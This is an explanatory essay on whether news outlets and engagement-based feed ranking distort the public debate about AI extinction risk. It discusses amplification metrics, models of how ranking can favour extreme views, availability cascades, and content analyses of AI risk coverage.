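# How News Coverage and Social-Media Ranking Affect the Public Debate about AI Risk

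## The claim and what it would take to test it

Some critics of the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) say that news outlets and social-media platforms exaggerate the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. Others say that journalists make a serious warning about that danger sound like a fringe belief. Both complaints concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. They also concern selection, because editors and feed algorithms determine which small part of the debate most people see.

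The first complaint was prominent in September 2026, after a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public, partly for clicks, that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued more mildly that AI already does harm and carries real risks, and that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. He also faulted the media for rarely separating what the researcher was in a position to know from what he was guessing.

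The second complaint is the theme of Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, an essay for a series of predictions about journalism in 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do everything humans can do.) According to the essay, most journalists roll their eyes at the subject and dismiss it as a marketing stunt by technology executives. The essay compares this with coverage of climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988, but for decades afterwards newsrooms presented a scientific consensus as one side of a dispute.

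The two complaints could both be accurate, because they were made nearly two years apart and one is about the amount of coverage while the other is about its tone. A newspaper could print a warning every day and still treat each one as a curiosity. But the disagreement began before that two-year period. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and CNN (2023) thought a warning could hardly be more urgent. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the same period as a flood of doomsday scenarios, including a *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Whether that was too much coverage or too little depends on what it is compared with.

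### The range of views

People at one end of the debate think catastrophe is close to certain, usually on the condition that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without much better ways of controlling it. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, for example, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He says only that most people "could" die in that case.

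Others give moderate probabilities. A person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a similar catastrophe is known as p(doom). The figures in the same article range from 10% to 25%, though it mentions that some people go far higher. These figures don't all refer to the same event. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

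The newsletter Interconnects considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. Others prioritise the harm that AI does now. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Philip Ball is the most dismissive of the three. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry imposed.

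These views can be placed on a single scale for some purposes but not others, because concern about present harms is a view about priorities and p(doom) is a view about likelihood. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still think that discriminatory algorithms deserve attention first. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) disputes the popular picture of two camps, one worried about bias and inequality and the other about extinction. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people belong to neither, including open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and much of the world outside the rich countries. The three authors knew of no attempt to map the full range of views. They also think that traditional and social media both overstate the conflict. This alleged distortion is separate from the question of whether doom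 gets too much coverage.

An extreme position is a view near either end of the range held by a stated group, whether or not the view is true. Which views count as extreme depends on the group, so a 10% chance of extinction may be an ordinary estimate in an AI lab and an extreme one in another workplace. It also depends on the question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A person with a p(doom) of 20% can accept that finding, because the 20% is about systems that do not exist yet. A reporter who presented the two as opposing views would be suggesting a disagreement where there may be none.

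### From a statement to a policy

A view has to pass through several people before it affects policy, and it can be misunderstood at the first step, when someone states it. Axios explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

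Then an editor or a feed selects it. Views of videos by ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns on existential risk, show how much this step matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The collaboration drew about two hundred times as many views, but this difference doesn't measure how many people agree with ControlAI.

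Next, people who see the view form beliefs about what other people believe, which social scientists call second-order beliefs. Someone who scrolls past ten predictions of doom may decide that half the country is terrified, even if all ten came from three accounts. That person may reach this conclusion without changing their own mind about AI.

Pollsters then ask people for their opinions. They may also ask about salience, which is how important people consider AI compared with other issues. News can raise salience without changing opinions. Finally, officials read the polls and infer what voters want.

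Real events can skip steps in this chain because officials read the news and X as well as polls. Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers within days of the resignation post, but we cannot tell from the timing alone whether the post, a poll or a long-held conviction moved him. Later steps also shape earlier ones, because people who want to influence policy choose their statements and messengers with the later steps in mind. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that creators are a big part of how the public gets its information. Evidence for one step therefore does not by itself establish the next, since a feed could favour posts about doom without making anyone more afraid, and public fear could grow without officials noticing.

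### Feeds, and the baseline for amplification

A feed algorithm is a program that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. In engagement-based ranking, it orders posts by the reactions it predicts from that user: likes, replies, reposts, clicks, viewing time. In simplified form, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k \Pr(u \text{ has reaction } k \text{ to } p)$$

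where $w_k$ is the weight that the platform gives to each kind of reaction. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Nothing in the formula refers to AI, to extremity or to truth. If extreme posts rise, they rise because users react to them, and whether users do so is a matter for experiment.

Amplification is the extra exposure that a post gets under one ranking compared with a stated alternative. The usual alternative is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) gives a definition that later researchers took up. For a set of posts $T$, take the share of users with the ranked feed who encounter at least one of them, and the same share among users with the chronological feed:

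$$a(T)=\left(\frac{\text{share reached, ranked}}{\text{share reached, chronological}}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second see a post from $T$, the amplification is 50%.

Other researchers measure amplification differently, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For individual accounts, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) subtracts the number of an author's posts in the chronological timelines from the number in the engagement-based ones. Suppose one author goes from 2 posts in the chronological timelines to 4 in the engagement-based ones, and another goes from 100 to 120. The first author gains more by the ratio of post counts (100% against 20%), but the second gains more by the difference (20 posts against 2).

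The baseline matters even more than the arithmetic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each test account browses both of X's feeds, the ranked "For You" and the chronological "Following", so that differences between accounts cannot explain the result. The drawback is that activity in one feed may affect what X shows in the other. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) instead compares what left- or right-leaning accounts see with what politically balanced accounts see. On that measure, an author whom X promoted equally to everybody would score zero, however heavy the promotion. The measure therefore detects tailoring to the user's politics but would miss a general tilt towards alarming posts.

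A chronological feed is not a neutral sample of opinion either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by making an account's visibility strictly proportional to how much it posts. An activist who posts fifty times a day therefore gets fifty times as much space in a follower's feed as a friend who posts once. Suppose 5% of users think AI doom is nearly certain, and they write 30% of the posts about AI in a chronological feed. A ranked feed then cuts their share to 15%. Measured by share of posts, amplification is minus 50%, but the view still takes up three times the space that its number of holders would suggest, so both defenders and critics of the algorithm could cite the result correctly.

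*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of amplification did not examine the algorithms' internal components. Comparing two feeds from outside can show how much more of something people see in one than in the other, but usually not which part of the system is responsible.

### Distortion compared with whom

Distortion is a measurable gap between the mix of views people see and the mix that a stated reference group holds. Without a reference group, the term has no definite meaning. The figures in this table are invented, and each column sums to 100%.

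| View | Coverage | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe nearly certain | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Moderate probability of catastrophe | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Present harms matter most | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| No serious risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |

One simple measure of the gap between two columns is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The gap between coverage and researchers is zero, so the newspaper's coverage matches researchers' views exactly. The gap between coverage and the public is 30 percentage points, so editors would have to replace 30 of every 100 items to match public opinion.

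Coverage that gives equal room to both sides of a question may also reflect a divided public while badly misrepresenting specialists who mostly agree. This is the failure in climate coverage that Transformer refers to. The comparison applies to AI only to the extent that AI researchers agree with one another, which has to be measured with surveys. The size of the gap between coverage and either public or specialist opinion doesn't show how large the risk is, because coverage that matches researchers' views exactly will still be wrong if the researchers are wrong.

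The comparison has to be with specialists to find out whether readers learn what specialists think, and with the public to find out whether readers misjudge their neighbours. People who complain about coverage seldom say which group they mean, though their choice may explain much of the disagreement. The Transformer essay appeals to what people at AI companies expect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an Anthropic employee, who watches rapidly improving systems all day and spends evenings with colleagues who do the same, with the many Americans who find AI sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. Lab staff know the systems best, but they also chose to work at the labs, so their views may differ from those of researchers elsewhere. Marcus cautioned that the thinking revealed by the resignation post was presumably not universal even inside the companies.

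What people see, the other side of the comparison, needs to be measured with the same care. A count of articles gives a local paper's column the same weight as a post with 110 million views. The choice of articles also matters, because doom will look rarer in a sample of all AI stories than in a sample of stories about AI risk. Research on AI news as a whole, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, suggests that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, with sensational stories about extinction as one part of it.

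### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers mainly use content analysis to study which views appear in the news. They sort a defined set of articles into categories by fixed rules and count them. The counts describe what outlets published, so any conclusion about readers also requires audience figures. Experiments on feeds can isolate how a ranking affects what users see, but many of them are about party politics, and extending their results to AI requires an argument. The resignation post shows that a warning can reach an enormous audience, but a single case can't establish how often warnings do.

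Surveys of researchers and polls of the public measure the mix of views in each group, but both are prone to nonresponse bias and wording effects. Nonresponse bias arises when people who answer differ from those who do not, as might happen if worried researchers were keener to fill in a questionnaire about catastrophe. A wording effect is a change in the answers caused by how the question is phrased. To learn whether exposure changes beliefs, researchers can show warnings to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves afterwards, though a few minutes with one article is a poor substitute for months of news. Evidence for the last step comes from hearings, speeches and bills, in which officials cite polls and stories. A citation proves that an official or an aide knew of the poll, but it is much weaker evidence that the poll changed the official's mind, since politicians also look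 for numbers to support what they already meant to do.

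## Theory: why selecting for attention could favour the extremes

A system that selects for attention can favour extreme positions even if nobody who runs it wants it to. This can happen if people with strong views react more than people with mild ones and those reactions determine what everybody else sees.

### A worked example

Adding up a post's engagement-based scores for all readers gives its total:

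$$S(p)=\sum_k w_k N_k(p)$$

where $N_k(p)$ is the number of readers who would have reaction $k$ if they all saw post $p$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reaction. X describes the score in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted reactions, though it calculates the score separately for each user.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 readers think AI catastrophe is nearly certain, 10 think there is no danger, and 80 are in the middle. The ranking system gives a post one point for each like or reply. A moderate post gets likes from 4 of the 80 readers in the middle and no response from the rest, so it scores 4. A post that predicts certain doom gets likes from 3 of the 10 readers who agree with it and angry replies from 2 of the 10 who think there is no danger. It scores 5 and ranks first, although all 80 readers in the middle ignore it. Small changes to these assumptions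 can reverse the order.

| Assumption | Moderate post | Doom post | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 5 | Doom |
| Replies count double | 4 | 7 | Doom |
| Replies count for nothing | 4 | 3 | Moderate |
| 10% of the middle reacts to the moderate post | 8 | 5 | Moderate |
| 10% of the middle reacts and replies count double | 8 | 7 | Moderate |
| 8 readers at each end, 84 in the middle | 4.2 | 4 | Moderate |

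Two fifths of the doom post's original score comes from people who think it is wrong. A platform that gave replies more weight to encourage conversation would therefore help posts that people argue about. But the doom post's lead is fragile, because the two posts tie if 6.25% of people in the middle react instead of 5%.

The total also assumes that everyone sees the same list. If the feed predicted each reader's reactions separately, the 80 people in the middle would see the moderate post first, since they never react to the doom post. The doom post would come first for its 10 supporters and for its 10 opponents, who react to it because it makes them angry. In this example, extreme posts can spread to the middle only if the feed uses some people's reactions to decide what other people see.

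### Popularity that feeds on itself

Many rankings use one person's reactions to decide what another sees, and this creates a loop. A popular item moves up the list, gets more clicks because it is higher, and becomes more popular still. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models this loop mathematically. In the model, readers want to know some uncertain quantity, such as the severity of climate change, and each begins with a noisy impression of it. They tend to click on items that match their own side and on items near the top. They may then "highlight" (like or share) what they clicked on. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the engagement reward.

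The model assumes that people with extreme views highlight more. In its simplest version, the probability that a reader is the kind of person who highlights things is

$$1-e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the distance of the reader's view from the centre, in standard deviations. That gives 0% at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. If $\eta$ is zero, clicks form a single hump around the centre. As $\eta$ rises, the hump splits into two, one on each side.

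The two humps sit short of the outermost positions because hardly any readers are there to do the highlighting. The model assumes that readers' views follow a normal distribution, in which case active readers are most numerous about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, with about 12% of all readers further out on each side. The model therefore predicts an advantage for sizeable committed minorities. If very few readers are near-certain of doom, a p(doom) of 50% might rank higher than one of 99%.

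Germano and colleagues call the effect "crowding out the truth", because the items that people click on are further from the truth on average. But this result depends partly on their modelling assumption that readers' impressions centre on the truth. If the truth about AI risk were near one end of the range, the same ranking would bring some readers closer to it. The prediction that the mix of views shifts outwards doesn't depend on where the truth is.

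### Testing the loop with people

The model in D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, which first circulated in October 2025, is a version of this theory that can be tested on people. It places readers and articles on a five-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. Left, centre and right readers each have their own ranking, and a second parameter, $\lambda$, sets the degree of personalisation. When someone clicks on an article, its popularity in a given group's ranking rises by

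$$(1+\eta h)(1-\lambda o)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the reader highlights the article and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is 1 if the reader belongs to a different group and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda=0$ everybody sees the same list. At $\lambda=1$ each group's list depends only on that group's behaviour.

To measure how people behave, the researchers showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about a single event. Each person saw lists on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, picked one article per list, and said whether they would like or share it. Each step up the list made an article about 1.09 times as likely to be clicked, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People also preferred articles from their own side.

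People with extreme views did react more. About 50% of extreme-left and 47% of extreme-right participants highlighted the article they had chosen, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. This supports the model's key assumption, but the gap is much smaller than in the invented example, where 30% of people at one end like the doom post and only 5% of people in the middle like the moderate one. Many participants who took an extreme position on a topic described their general politics as moderate, so the most active people may be moderates who feel strongly about one issue.

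In simulations using these measurements, extremism and polarisation both rose as $\lambda$ and $\eta$ rose. Extremism here is the average distance of clicked articles from the political centre, and polarisation is the gap between what left and right readers click on. Personalisation had the stronger effect on both.

They then tested the loop itself with 1,534 participants, whose choices changed the list that later participants saw. They ran 24 separate rankings, three for each combination of topic and algorithm, with about 253 interactions in each. Half the rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone ($\lambda=0$, $\eta=0$). The other half used full personalisation and an engagement reward of 100, so a click with a like added 101 points and a click without one added 1.

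In the rankings that counted only clicks, centrist articles ranked 2.4 out of 10 on average. Under the other algorithm they fell to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's, while extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 on the right's list. Left and right readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Extremism rose for all four topics, though the rise was not statistically significant for climate change. Polarisation rose for every topic except gender.

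This is good evidence that the loop can work, but weaker evidence about how much it matters on a real platform. The experiment changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. A reward of 100 is also a drastic setting. Each condition and topic had only three rankings, too few to test for significance with each ranking as one observation, although blocks of 10 to 50 clicks gave the same pattern as individual clicks. Participants could like or share but not reply, so the experiment did not test what angry opponents contribute to the loop.

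The algorithm moved left and right readers outwards but did not significantly change the clicks of centre readers, much as separate predictions for each reader would in the invented example. The result for centre readers limits what the experiment can show about the public debate as a whole.

Visible popularity may strengthen the loop. In a follow-up study, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026), 204 participants chose articles from similar lists that displayed likes and shares, with both positions and counts assigned at random. The top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most likes received 21%, and the one with the fewest 7.2%. A popular item could therefore gain clicks from both its position and its count. But the researchers had exaggerated the differences between counts to make them noticeable, so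 ordinary differences may have a smaller effect.

### News values

Editors choose stories by fairly stable criteria that researchers call news values. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, looked for ten of these in 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014. A story could have several. Bad news was the most common, appearing in 442 stories (62%), followed by surprise in 345 (49%). Powerful people and institutions featured in 216 (30%), and good news in 137 (19%). Harcup and O'Neill then proposed a longer list, which made conflict a separate news value and added "shareability", the likelihood that people will share a story or comment on it.

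These figures can't show how strongly editors prefer bad news, because the sample contains no rejected stories, and perhaps most of the events editors could have covered that month were bad. Harcup and O'Neill also accept that such counts can't fully separate which stories a newspaper chooses from how it writes them up.

A researcher who leaves a famous company and warns of human extinction meets several of these criteria: bad news, surprise, conflict, a powerful institution and enormous potential impact. A scientist who sees no danger is less newsworthy alone but useful as an opponent. Someone who puts the risk at 3%, with wide uncertainty, offers neither alarm nor conflict. News values might therefore favour alarm first, flat denial second and uncertainty last, whereas the feed models treat the two extremes alike.

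But prominence can also favour less extreme views. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is far from either end of the scale, and newspapers report it because of who he is. Surprise also wears off, so repeated warnings need something new to attract attention. Good news has some news value too, which helps stories about AI curing diseases.

Newsrooms and social-media feeds also influence each other. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of the five largest Dutch newspapers in which readers' clicks affected the selection of news. In their own small sample of 25 British stories that people shared most in 2014, 17 were entertaining, 14 contained bad news and only 3 concerned the powerful. The most popular story on Facebook was a set of pictures of icicles. Selecting for attention may sometimes favour stories about other subjects over any position on AI.

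### Cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation of why a claim becomes more believable as it spreads, which neither a ranking formula nor a list of news values provides. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it easier to recall and more plausible, and so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two reasons why people join in.

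One is that they learn from each other, which produces an informational cascade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people judge in turn whether some technology is dangerous. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and each hears all the earlier verdicts. If the first two people say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own hunch is "safe", because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up saying "dangerous" based on only two hunches.

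If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.6^2}\approx 31\%$$

If the same hundred people wrote down their hunches privately and counted them, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. In the cascade, each person makes the best use of what they have heard, but their verdict adds no information for the next person. The number of people who repeat a warning is therefore poor evidence for it unless they judged it independently.

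The other reason is reputation. People say what seems acceptable to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein describe an imaginary resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State notorious for buried chemical waste. At first she thinks the press is overreacting, and she meets neighbours who agree. Then the sceptics fall silent one by one, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "unavailability cascade" for the way a view becomes less available as the opposing view becomes more so.

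Most of Kuran and Sunstein's examples are scares that they consider exaggerated, but the mechanism also works when the claim is true. They note that it can also suppress concern about very serious dangers. If people who warn about a real problem get a reputation as fanatics, others who privately agree will keep quiet. Activists who draw attention to the problem may then do a public service. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who draw attention to a danger "availability entrepreneurs" and think that many, perhaps most, of them more or less believe their own warnings, partly because their friends do.

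Both complaints about AI coverage fit this theory. One cascade could lead journalists to scoff at the idea of extinction, while another leads people to share predictions of doom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the idea to the resignation post of September 2026 and concluded that the post's reach did not show that its claim was more credible than earlier ones. Cascades can also be local, so an AI lab and a newsroom could settle on opposite views at the same time.

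A cascade is hard to tell from a justified change of mind, because in both cases a growing number of people say the same thing. The difference is whether the later speakers have evidence of their own. A dangerous incident or a more capable model gives many people at once a new reason to worry, so concern can rise after such an event without a cascade.

### When the prediction fails, and whether AI risk is such a case

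The prediction fails if too few readers are at the ends. In the invented example, each end needs at least 9 of the 100 readers. The camp that is nearly certain of doom may well be large enough among people who follow AI researchers on X but too small among newspaper readers, so the same post could do well with one audience and badly with the other.

The argument also fails if people with moderate views react as much as people at the extremes. D'Ignazi and colleagues expect weaker amplification where engagement is less concentrated, and suggest checking Reddit, Wikipedia and Bluesky. They chose four controversial topics for their study, and AI risk may not divide people along such familiar lines. People who expect extinction have an obvious reason to post about it constantly, while those who see no danger have less reason to bring it up unless someone provokes them. If they post accordingly,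 the ranking would mainly favour those who expect extinction.

The models also place all views on a single line, which leaves out people whose main concern is present harms. Suppose that 20 of the 80 readers in the middle have this concern, and that 30% of them react to a post about discriminatory algorithms. That post scores 6, higher than the prediction of doom, even though it is at neither end of the p(doom) scale.

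A post can also be extreme in tone without being extreme in position. According to Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, an essay by a social psychologist, feeds amplify prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional content. An indignant post about a 10% risk could therefore outrank a dry one about near-certain catastrophe. Well-known scientists with moderate estimates could also benefit from their prestige.

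Platforms can weaken the effect by subtracting points for reactions that signal annoyance. If 2% of the middle clicked "not interested" on the doom post, and each click subtracted one point, its score would drop from 5 to 3.4 and the moderate post would win. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* found that an earlier version of the platform's formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback like this. But an angry reply does not count as a "not interested" click, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports research in which X's algorithm learned what users hated and showed them more of it. This safeguard therefore seems weak, at least on X. Platforms that want engagement still have a choice, since *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Tucker, Willer and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a field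 experiment that content that bridges divides need not conflict with engagement.

Cascades stop when people have good information of their own. They are least likely to have it about AI extinction, which nobody has experienced and few can assess for themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns a good deal about its mistakes but very little about whether a far more capable system would escape human control. On that question, most people have to rely on what others appear to believe, which leaves them open to cascades of both alarm and dismissal.

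## Content analyses: what news coverage of AI risk contains

Researchers who have counted articles found that predictions of extinction made up a small part of the news about AI, at least up to late 2024. Their share should be large if editors favoured alarm as strongly as the theory of news values allows. However, the counts do not measure how prominent the articles about extinction were.

### How often existential risk appears

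The largest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), covers 27 countries. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of world news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only national news outlets and dropped satirical, conspiratorial and otherwise questionable sites. That left links to 163,314 articles, but they could retrieve the text of only 42,853, about a quarter, because of paywalls and dead links.

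GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarised each negative effect separately, and assigned each summary to a category of risk. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. An article counted towards each category that any of its summaries fell into, so many articles counted towards several.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
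|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of the six, with about 1,180 articles. That is 7.2% of the articles that report something bad about AI, and about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. Neither figure fits the claim that extinction stories dominate the news.

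The ranking is less informative than the percentages. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and kept the six for which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the items that human coders had assigned to them. The six they dropped include ethical risks and failures of AI systems. Existential risk could therefore rank anywhere from fifth to eleventh among all twelve. The categories also differ in breadth. "Societal" combines economic harm (25.3% of articles) with deception and manipulation (18.5%), while "existential" is close to a single topic. Even so, privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) each appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk.

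When the researchers compared GPT-4o with human coders on 1,060 summaries, it put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. But even if the model missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and added none by mistake, their true share would be only about 10%, too small to support the claim that existential risk dominates coverage. The articles missing from the sample are a bigger concern, because newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently from free ones.

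The method also counts passing mentions, so a long feature about jobs with one sentence on extinction would count towards both categories. The articles mentioned an average of nearly three negative effects each. The number of articles mainly about extinction must therefore be lower than 1,180, perhaps much lower.

More importantly for the question of extreme positions, these are counts of topics, not views. An article can count as coverage of existential risk whether the scientist it quotes puts the chance of extinction at 90% or at 1%. A column that ridicules the idea might count too, if the model treated the ridiculed prediction as a reported harm. The 7.2% is therefore little evidence for or against the complaint that journalists treat a serious warning as a fringe belief. It also can't be compared directly with the p(doom) figures researchers give in surveys, because a newspaper could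 devote 7% of its critical AI coverage to extinction and present the chance of it as negligible, overwhelming, or anything in between.

An earlier analysis, described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, came closer to sorting views. It proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism (the view that AI development should go faster). These categories would separate people who fear AI from people who want more of it sooner, but not a p(doom) of 10% from one of 99%.

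### Differences between countries and between left and right

The share of articles that mentioned existential risk varied little by region. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for outlets it rates as left-wing. Outlets near the political centre reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

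The same three researchers looked at politics more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used the same database and period, but covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They retrieved 31,252 (17.5%) of the articles they found, and 12,385 of these reported negative effects. GPT-4o sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Its classifications matched those of human coders much more often than in the 27-country study.

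This scheme has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" along with unreliable chatbots. That category appeared in 20.0% of the US articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six countries. Quoting the 20% as the share of coverage about AI escaping human control would probably more than double the true figure, since that topic did not exceed 9.0% in any region of the 27-country study.

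For the comparison of left and right, the researchers used 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets. These are the shares of each group's articles that mention four of the risks:

| Risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

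Right-wing and left-wing outlets made nearly opposite complaints that fell into the same categories. Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported fears that governments would misuse AI to suppress conservative opinion, and that chatbots had learned a left-wing bias from Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets reported that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories, and that mortgage approval algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour.

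Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed on the safety of AI systems. Left-wing outlets tended to write about current failures, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets concentrated on the dangers that very capable AI might pose, including loss of control and the destruction of humanity. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts. The contrast agrees with the 9.1% and 6.8% figures from the 27-country study, but the two studies draw on overlapping articles, so one does not independently confirm the other. The right-wing group also has only about 460 articles, and a few prolific outlets could account for much of the difference.

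These results cast some doubt on the idea that only one political side talks about extinction. They also suggest that a reader's choice of newspaper affects which AI dangers they read about, although the difference in coverage of existential risk is only 2.3 percentage points.

### Tone: hype, caution or drama

Critics of AI journalism often accuse it of hype, which may mean either excessive enthusiasm or excessive fear. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested mainly for excessive enthusiasm in 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that had AI as a central topic. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, such as the benefits and costs it mentioned and the people it cited.

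Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The authors nevertheless call the tone cautious, because grand promises were rare and most articles were about everyday, present uses of AI. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises was more common than grand promises. The most common cost, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment.

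The study appeared in January 2026, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It is therefore not evidence that newspapers ignore extinction now. Vicsek and colleagues themselves think that later coverage amplified what they call "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe. Their study is more useful as a baseline for later coverage, since three leading US newspapers hardly wrote about extinction when AI seemed to be stagnating.

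João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists had not systematically hyped AI. The newspapers instead presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what would happen.

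Magalhães and Smit call this "mediated technological drama", in which, they say, journalists take part in the drama they report. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and the researchers consider such comparisons a sign of existential fear. The comparisons might explain how coverage could leave readers with a sense of danger even though few articles predict extinction. A story about a new chatbot or a trade dispute can easily include half a sentence comparing AI to the atomic bomb. But finding these comparisons in all three newspapers does not show how many articles contain them, and a nuclear comparison may refer to an arms race between states rather than the end of humanity.

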